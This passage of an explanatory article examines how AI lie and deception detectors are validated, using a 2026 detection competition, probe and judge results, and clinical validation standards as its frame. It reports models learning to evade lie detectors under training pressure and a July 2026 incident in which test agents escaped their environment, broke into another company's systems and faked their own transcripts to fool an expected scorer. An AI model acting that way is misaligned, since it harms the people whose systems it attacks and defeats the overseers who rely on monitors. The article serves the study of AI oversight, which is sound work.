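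Current detectors are far from this standard. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model's denial is a lie, and uses a detector that is right 65% of the time on both lies and honest answers. If the detector doesn't flag the denial, the chance that it is a lie is still 35%. The best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the study, and that was on prompted lies. With 91% accuracy on both lies and honest answers, the chance would be 9%. Asking more questions would help less than one might expect, because a detector that misses one lie about a hidden goal will probably miss others about the same goal.

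A detector that scored higher on the current test models might still fail in real use. A capable model might recognise that researchers were testing a lie detector and lie more obviously than it would in real use. Ordinary training might also teach a model to hide its lies better than a small research team could teach it to. Cooney and colleagues therefore want one team to train models to evade the detectors while another tries to detect their lies. To improve the detectors, they suggest training them on many different test models and using activations from more than one layer.

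## Aletheia's Quest: independent testing on hidden data

A competition in July 2026 divided the work roughly as Cooney and colleagues suggest, with some teams producing lies and others trying to detect them. Cadenza Labs, whose researchers had helped create Liars' Bench, ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers run large open models remotely and read their activations. In *Red Team*, its call for teams to write the datasets, Cadenza Labs said the organisers mainly wanted to know which methods detect lies best and how much white-box access adds to black-box tools.

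### How the competition worked

Nine independent teams prepared the datasets in advance, according to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). Each team received $10,000 plus computing costs, and another $15,000 if its data met an agreed specification. The organisers asked for lies, as defined in Liars' Bench, that would be hard for current methods to detect, and told the teams to keep their data private until the competition ended.

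Teams could practise with their detectors on development data and on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, with scores shown on a public leaderboard. The final ranking depended on the average AUROC over hidden datasets. The detectors monitored ordinary and fine-tuned models from three families: Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super.

Detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 conversations, according to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that entered the competition. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the monitored model further questions, and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The white-box track also allowed access to the monitored model's activations and token probabilities. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector.

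### Scores on the public leaderboard

The table shows the range of AUROCs across the three model families, then the averages over both datasets.

| | Iris | Notus | Average AUROC | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.758 | 0.681 |
| Organisers' best probe | 0.48 to 0.95 | 0.46 to 0.62 | 0.644 | 0.538 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.926 | 0.832 |
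| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.945 | 0.890 |

The organisers' judge already did so well on Iris that EleutherAI's black-box entry could hardly improve on it. Nearly all the improvement was on Notus, where the average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.88. Another of the organisers' baselines, the Did-You-Lie probe from Cooney and colleagues, averaged only 0.565.

EleutherAI's balanced accuracies are lower than its AUROCs, but this can happen even with the best thresholds. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the highest balanced accuracies possible at these AUROCs are about 0.85 and 0.88. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.89 for the organisers' judge on Iris. Its actual balanced accuracy was 0.82, so its threshold was probably poor.

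The black-box entry's balanced accuracy of 0.832 still means many false alarms. If it makes mistakes equally often on lies and honest answers, it flags about 17% of honest answers. With one lie in every 100 answers, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

EleutherAI's black-box method passes each conversation through the judge four times:

1. The judge sees the question with the model's reply hidden, and answers it from its own knowledge.
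2. It rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out hedging and any comic or theatrical style.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest (A) or deceptive (B). A single false claim is enough to make a reply deceptive.
4. It makes the same decision with the two options in the opposite order, to cancel out any preference for the first.

The method is largely a fact-checker. It will tend to label a false answer a lie even when the model believes the answer, so a company using it on ordinary traffic would also catch hallucinations.

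The white-box entry adds a second score, based on the probabilities the monitored model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether the reply was accurate and honest. The prompt presents the model's own conversation as if it were auditing another model. EleutherAI used an activation probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims to check.

EleutherAI led both leaderboards for most of the month. SAIN overtook it on the last day, with AUROCs of roughly 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. SAIN used a distilled LoRA fine-tune, extensive prompting and a single pass through the model, and ran in about half the permitted time.

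### Why leaderboard scores belong to development

Teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes. EleutherAI made 26 submissions in the first two weeks, while its balanced accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.87. Its two researchers, working with coding agents, built and tested about 290 detector variants in a month. They used most of their submissions to decide what to try next. They were therefore using the leaderboard to develop the detector, as if a hospital kept revising a risk model after checking it on the same patients.

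Luck probably explains little of the resulting optimism. If each combination of dataset and model family has 200 lies and 200 honest answers, and the true AUROC is 0.93, the average AUROC over all six combinations has a sampling error of about 0.005. The best of 26 equally good detectors would then look about 0.01 better than it is, or less if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

The bigger danger is that a team keeps whatever works on the kinds of lie in Iris and Notus. EleutherAI noticed that two versions could differ by only a few thousandths on the leaderboard but behave very differently on a new kind of deception, so it assembled 6,168 examples from 28 datasets to test its detectors more widely. That was sensible, but those datasets also became development data once the team used them to choose between versions.

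The hidden test is much closer to external validation in medicine, because other people wrote the data and the organisers ran the finished detectors on it. One entrant, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, is an example of a finished detector. The team published the probe's exact weights and threshold with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file.

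The test still falls short of the clinical ideal in some ways. The hidden datasets used the same three model families as the validation data, so they tested transfer to new lies much more than transfer to new models. They also didn't represent any particular setting where someone would use a detector, because the organisers had asked for difficult lies rather than typical ones.

Ranking teams by AUROC also gave them no reason to produce calibrated probabilities or a threshold that would hold on new data. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a contest later in 2026 to predict whether AI systems had answered questions correctly, instead used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A detector that gives every lie a probability of 0.9 and every honest answer 0.8 has a perfect AUROC. On equal numbers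 of each, its Brier score is 0.325, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

### Results on the hidden data

Al Zami and colleagues tested their own detectors on the hidden datasets, using a protocol fixed before they looked at any test data, and compared the results with 30 published entries. Their figures cover eight of the ten hidden datasets, because the other two involved models with hidden goals whose files they could not access.

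The best white-box entry, which had the monitored model judge its own transcript, had an average AUROC of 0.868 on those eight. This top score is about 0.10 lower than SAIN's 0.97 on the public leaderboard, though the two scores may belong to different teams. Al Zami and colleagues compare only white-box entries, so their results don't show how far the black-box scores fell.

| Hidden dataset | Lies / all answers | Plain probe | Best white-box entry on that dataset |
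|---|---|---|---|
| Secret belief that the user is female | 74 / 154 | 0.895 | 0.992 |
| Secret belief that the user is male | 75 / 155 | 0.814 | 0.986 |
| Harm | 100 / 200 | 0.821 | 0.977 |
| AuditBench, self-promotion | 34 / 182 | 0.825 | 0.946 |
| AuditBench, invented citations | 30 / 176 | 0.862 | 0.945 |
| AuditBench, animal welfare | 26 / 172 | 0.783 | 0.886 |
| Echoblast | 200 / 400 | 0.766 | 0.865 |
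| Blood on the Clocktower | 200 / 400 | 0.505 | 0.610 |

Blood on the Clocktower is a party game in which some players have secret roles and lie about them. No white-box entry did much better than chance on it. Since the overall winner can't have scored above 0.610 there, it must have averaged at least 0.905 on the other seven datasets, about the same as EleutherAI's white-box average on Notus (0.903). Much of the drop from the leaderboard may therefore have come from dropping an easy dataset and adding a very hard one, rather than from overfitting.

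Differences in topic may again explain part of the high scores, because the range for random directions reached 0.80 or higher on five of the eight datasets.

Some of the data may also have been less new than the rules were meant to ensure. The two gender datasets each contain 80 honest answers, which matches the 80 control questions that Cooney and colleagues put to their gender models. Cooney and colleagues had also trained the three AuditBench behaviours into models. They published their work in June, before the competition began, and EleutherAI used examples from it for practice. The hidden answers may have been new, but entrants could have prepared for these kinds of lie.

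Al Zami and colleagues trained the plain probe on the usual pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. It averaged 0.784 on the hidden data and would have placed fifth among the 30 entries. They had found almost the same average (0.78) for this kind of probe on the Liars' Bench data for Llama and Gemma. Their deceptive-role direction, which they had developed with Liars' Bench in view, fell from 0.90 on those two models to 0.705 on the hidden data.

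Fitting the direction too closely to the benchmark would produce this pattern. But the direction had already failed on an older Qwen model, and some of the hidden datasets use a newer one, so the change of model may partly explain the result. The result also depended on whether they removed the models' written reasoning from the transcripts. When they kept it, the direction's average rose to 0.799, which would have placed it third.

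### Lies that a fact-checker can catch

EleutherAI's main criticism is that many of the competition's lies were false statements about the world. For example, the development data includes model answers that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and that hydrogen has an atomic number of 2. A judge can catch such lies without any information about the model's beliefs or aims. EleutherAI expects this approach to work less well as models become more capable, because a weak judge can't check claims about work beyond its abilities. EleutherAI wrote this criticism before the final results, and the hidden datasets on secret beliefs and party games address part of it.

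A judge can sometimes detect a lie even if the reply contains no claim to check. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. EleutherAI then paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know the answer. The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest.

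Three judges from different model families separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although they read identical replies. Predicting the group from whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question itself gave a higher AUROC, about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so a judge that can answer a question can guess that another model can too.

This makes some white-box results harder to interpret, such as the AUROC of 0.793 that Al Zami and colleagues' knowledge direction reached on Llama's identical denials. EleutherAI's test used different questions and a different model, and left out questions that Gemma answered correctly only some of the time. Even so, it shows that text alone can produce an AUROC of that size. A white-box detector of false denials should have to beat a judge that simply tries to answer the question.

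EleutherAI also objects that the competition did not cover deception by omission. For example, an agent might run ten tests, see nine fail, and report only the one that passed. Every sentence in its report could be true. The organisers' labels record whether the last message states something the model believes is false, so they do not readily fit such a case.

### How much white-box access added

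On the public leaderboard, white-box entries scored about 0.02 higher in AUROC than black-box entries for both EleutherAI (0.945 vs. 0.926) and SAIN (roughly 0.97 vs. 0.95). EleutherAI's gap in balanced accuracy is larger, at 0.058, but part of that gap comes from the thresholds used. On Notus with the Nemotron models, EleutherAI's white-box entry had a lower AUROC than its black-box entry (0.905 vs. 0.923) but a higher balanced accuracy (0.850 vs. 0.762).

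Even the gain of 0.02 is weak evidence that activations help. EleutherAI's white-box entry gives equal weight to the judge's score and the monitored model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", and seldom uses its probe. EleutherAI suspects that other strong white-box entries were also mostly black-box. Team JSR trained a probe on activations, but took them from the trusted judge as it read the conversation, not from the model that might have lied.

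EleutherAI found its own probes unreliable. It tested five on its collection of 28 datasets, and each ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset, by a statistically significant margin. This is limited evidence, because a probe with no signal would have about an even chance of at least one such result in 28 tests at the usual 5% level. Al Zami and colleagues saw a clearer reversal on the hidden data. A detector that added their knowledge direction to the deceptive-role direction had an AUROC of 0.189 on Echoblast, where chance would give 0.5.

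The competition may have understated how well detectors can perform with black-box or white-box access. The small trusted judge limited the black-box entries. In the first week, team yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in the black-box track, higher than any white-box entry at that point, but the organisers disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. In the white-box track, the organisers corrected their starter code on 22 July, and Al Zami and colleagues could not establish whether the official runs on Qwen had read the fine-tuned models or the original one. If the runs read the original, the white-box entries were applied to a model without the hidden beliefs they were meant to detect.

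White-box access seems to help more when a judge has less information. In *Telling FIBS*, probes outperformed black-box monitors, but those monitors saw only an agent's actions, as the research organisation FAR.AI explains in *SynthDeception* (2026). A fairer comparison for the competition's question would run one detector on the hidden datasets both with and without the monitored model's activations.

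## Where detectors differ from clinical risk models

Aletheia's Quest came close to an external validation in medicine, but clinical standards rest on assumptions that may not hold for language models. In medicine, a disease doesn't change in ways that defeat a risk score, hospitals record the outcome being predicted, and a model usually stays in use long enough for its validation to matter. One advantage for detectors is that transcripts cost far less to collect than patient data.

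### Models that change in response to a detector

A language model can learn to evade a detector if its developers use the detector's outputs in training, because an undetected lie then earns at least as much reward as an honest answer. Diseases don't adapt to clinical risk models in this way, although doctors who act on a high predicted risk may prevent the event.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained small Llama models on the preferences of simulated labellers who had help from a lie-detecting probe. They first built about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. When choosing between the two replies, the labellers usually preferred the truth to a lie that the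 probe had caught, but usually preferred an uncaught lie to the truth.

Some models became honest, and others learned to lie undetected. Models that could try out their own answers during training sometimes lied in more than 85% of their replies. They became honest if the probe caught a large enough share of lies, or if the training kept them close enough to their starting point. Models that learned only from the fixed pairs lied in less than 25% of replies at realistic detection rates. Validating a detector before such training therefore can't show how well it will work afterwards.

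Even a validation done afterwards can be hard to interpret. Suppose a detector catches 80% of a model's 1,000 lies, and training then removes 90% of the lies it catches and none of those it misses. The detector now catches 80 lies and misses 200. Its true positive rate has fallen to 29%, although the model tells 72% fewer lies. The rate would also be 29% if the model still told 1,000 lies but had learned to hide most of them from the detector. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by counting all the lies, using labels that don't depend on the detector.

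A company can avoid most of this pressure by keeping the detector out of training and using it only for audits, though some of it returns if developers repeatedly choose the version of a model that sets off the fewest alarms. Models may also respond to monitoring that they merely expect. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the evaluation group METR, which found that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them, though no such scorer existed. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small.

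Researchers disagree about whether every new detector should be tested for robustness to training pressure. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 25 researchers who voted on principles for evaluating deception detectors. Nine of 16 votes were for dropping this principle from the list, mainly because participants saw it as a major research question of its own. One proposal was that authors just state whether they claim a detector is safe to train against. That seems fair, since a test on an unaltered model can support using the detector to monitor that model even if it doesn't support using it in training.

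### Cases that nobody has collected

Clinical validation needs a sample from the target population. For hallucination detectors, companies can collect one from ordinary use. A sample is harder to collect for strategic deception because, as Smith and colleagues argued in 2025, researchers had no examples they could label with confidence.

Rare diseases are only a partial parallel, because a large study can still include many cases. *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis* covers more than 1.4 million general practice patients, of whom 3,041 developed psychosis within six years. At one threshold, the model flagged 66% of them and 13% of the others, so only about 1% of the patients it flagged developed psychosis. The model performed weakly, but the thousands of cases let the researchers measure its performance precisely. A sample with no cases can't give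 a true positive rate, however large it is.

A company that never sees such cases can't conclude that the danger is small unless it knows how often its monitor misses them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI used a monitor based on GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that scheming and sabotage had appeared only in artificial tests. Zero cases in ten million records would normally suggest a rate below about three in ten million, but that assumes the monitor catches every case. If it catches one in ten, the limit is ten times higher, and if it catches none, the records set no limit. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in real traffic.

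Real cases of other serious misbehaviour have since accumulated. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a system for disclosing such cases and included six reports from the previous six months. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions by its model Claude. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions attacks on real people and systems by AI models, including Claude, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Somewhat like a registry for a rare disease, these reports give researchers real cases to test detectors on, but they include only cases that someone noticed, which are probably the easier ones to detect. Researchers would also have to establish what the model believed and intended in each case.

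For now, most detector tests have to use constructed cases, and evidence from medicine shows how misleading these can be. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* compares models built and tested on a full group of patients with models built and tested on selected cases and controls. Among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the positive predictive value was 14% in the full group and 64% in the selected sample.

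Part of the gap arises because the selected sample contained more cases, about 21% compared with 6%, judging by the published error rates. Correcting for that with the base-rate formula would reduce the 64% to about 31%, still more than twice the figure for the full group. The correction can't remove the rest of the gap because the selected cases and controls were evidently also easier to tell apart, as obvious lies and plainly honest answers would be.

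Constructed cases are more useful for rejecting a detector than for approving one. If a detector misses lies that a small research team trained into a model, there is little reason to trust it with subtler ones, provided the labels are right, but catching those lies doesn't show that it would catch subtler ones. The FAR.AI workshop's datasets group therefore gave low ratings to transcripts of simple instructed lies. Its favourite proposal was a contest between model trainers and monitors, much like the one Cooney and colleagues want, in which the monitoring team may question the model. Another group suggested reporting which attacks a monitor had withstood, instead of a pass or fail. This would make the limits of the evidence clear, though it would still not provide a sample of the target population.

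### How many transcripts a validation needs

Many clinical validation studies are too small. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% by chance.

They recommend basing the sample size on how precise each result needs to be. Researchers first state the performance they expect and the widest 95% confidence interval they would accept. The interval is about 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide, and the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. For the covid-19 model, estimating the AUROC precisely enough would take 347 patients and estimating the calibration slope would take 949, so the study needs 949. Narrowing the target width for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would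 raise the required sample to 2,137 patients, which they consider hard to justify.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, extend this approach to models that use a threshold, as most detector alarms do. For a false positive rate p measured on n independent honest transcripts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting the interval's width to w and solving for n gives

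n = (3.92/w)² × p(1 − p).

If the expected false positive rate is 0.1%, the required samples are as follows.

| Acceptable 95% confidence interval | Honest transcripts needed | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% to 0.15% | 15,351 | 15 |
| 0.08% to 0.12% | 95,944 | 96 |
| 0.09% to 0.11% | 383,776 | 384 |

The formula is only approximate when there are as few as 15 false alarms.

Few clinical studies could recruit 384,000 patients, but a company with a popular chatbot could easily collect that many transcripts. If nearly all the traffic is honest, reviewers can estimate the false positive rate by checking only the transcripts the detector flags. Checking 384 false alarms at five minutes each would take 32 hours.

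A large supply of transcripts mostly solves the problem of measuring false alarms, but measuring the true positive rate is much harder. To estimate a rate of 80% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 246 lies. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a lie, they would have to read about 246,000 transcripts, which would take 20,500 hours at five minutes each. Reading only the transcripts with high scores would save time but would leave out the lies that the detector misses.

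The formula also assumes that the transcripts are independent. Suppose researchers get their 384,000 transcripts by sampling 1,000 replies to each of 384 prompts. Replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. If the correlation between their false alarms is only 0.05, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 999 × 0.05, which leaves the equivalent of about 7,500 independent transcripts. Sampling more replies per prompt cannot raise that above 7,680. Adding a prompt is therefore closer to adding a patient to a clinical study than adding a reply is.

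Even a huge sample can come from the wrong population. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a selective health study of people aged 40 to 69, which leaves a model's performance at other ages uncertain. Similarly, testing a detector on a million trivia answers would leave its performance on fiction uncertain.

### Short model lifetimes

The University of Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis score came out about two years after the period its data covered, but it remained relevant because hospitals were still using the score. A language model may have several successors in that time. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within 2026, so a careful study of a detector on one model could easily come out after most users had moved to another.

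Sometimes nobody can test the old model again. When METR investigated the July incident, it could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, according to Henry. Researchers can still use a language model to judge the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had as evidence. But they can't use a probe without the model or saved activations.

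Clinical validations also go out of date. Riley and colleagues give the example of a covid-19 model whose developers built it on data from 66,705 patients and validated it on 8,239 others, with a calibration slope of 0.96. It still needs a new validation because vaccines and other interventions have changed the disease's course. Detectors should be easier to retest. Once a team has labelled prompts and working code, it can run a frozen detector on a new model without waiting months for patients' outcomes, though it has to check the labels again because the new model may have different knowledge or beliefs.

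Results from older models can also show how performance is changing. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors tended to do better on more capable models, but they measured this on prompted lies, and their judge relied heavily on written reasoning, which may be becoming less informative. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A judge validated on one model may therefore do worse on the next, even if the judge doesn't change.

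Researchers disagree about how useful tests on small models are. At the FAR.AI workshop, one group thought a lie-detector paper on a model with two billion parameters was probably useless, while others saw value in results from a model with seven billion. Tests on small models can show with little compute that a method fails, but a claim about a current frontier model requires a test on that model or a closely related one.

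### Whether strict standards delay safeguards

Strict standards could delay useful detectors. Gupta and colleagues consider this objection especially strong for risks like deception, which are easy to neglect because they are hard to measure. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a related case for monitoring a model's written reasoning. They accept that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, as all known oversight methods do, but recommend investing in it alongside other safeguards.

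The July incident seems to support them. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system was not running at the time. If OpenAI is right, an imperfect monitor would have been much better than none.

But that claim is about one incident that OpenAI had already studied. This is much like testing a risk model on a patient whose diagnosis the developers already know. The claim gives no information about false alarms or other kinds of incidents.

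If missed cases are very harmful, it is prudent to run a monitor and investigate even doubtful alarms, but not to trust the absence of an alarm. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." Investigators can follow up an alarm by examining the transcript and questioning the model, but they have nothing to follow up when the monitor misses a lie.

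Others worry that strict rules would discourage exploratory research, since nobody can validate an idea before trying it. Gupta and colleagues accept such research if early findings are presented as hypotheses. Participants at the FAR.AI workshop similarly wanted system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, to meet a higher standard than papers exploring new techniques. One suggested that developers of deployed detectors should have to state how they balance false alarms against missed cases, while research papers could leave this out.

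Gupta and colleagues warn that overclaiming can divert limited safety resources from real weaknesses, and that repeated exaggeration damages the field's credibility. One workshop group feared "safety washing" if companies deployed methods in settings where the methods' assumptions no longer held. A weak detector can also do direct harm if managers cut human review because they trust it.

Good validation can sometimes be quick. In the covid-19 example, estimating net benefit precisely enough at a risk threshold of 10% would take 38 patients, compared with 949 for the calibration slope. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) also finds that considerably smaller samples can be enough when the aim is to choose the best course of action rather than to measure calibration precisely. A company could run a small study to decide whether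 to try a detector, then collect more data while using it. This works less well for very rare lies, because a small study may contain none.

How much evidence a detector needs should depend on what people would stop doing because of it. If a company keeps all its other safeguards and uses the detector only to add transcripts to a reviewer's list, modest evidence is enough. If the company would use the detector to justify releasing a model it would otherwise hold back, it needs far stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues match their levels of evidence to uses in a similar way. The two cases roughly correspond to Cooney and colleagues' weak and strong hopes for lie detectors.

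### Monitors in use at the laboratories

By late 2026, the largest laboratories were already using detectors on their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a language model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The order makes sense because probes need little enough compute to run on everything. The later steps can remove many of the probes' false alarms, but they can't recover a case the probes miss unless some activity reaches them by another route.

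OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat it. These tests complement each other because recorded incidents are real but few and already known, simulated attacks are plentiful but artificial, and audits use the right population but may find very few serious cases. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discussed the external validity of its fixed tests and the problem that models may recognise when they are being tested.

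A detector's measured true positive rate also depends on the reference standard. AINews reports that the earlier monitor found every incident that employees had reported, as well as others they had missed. This shows that the monitor was a useful addition to human reports, but it doesn't establish the monitor's true positive rate, because both may have missed some of the same incidents.

On 3 December, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus in a similar direction, from fully explaining how models work to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less in future, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitors. Anthropic already runs some in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be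 a primary line of defence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. It warns that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.
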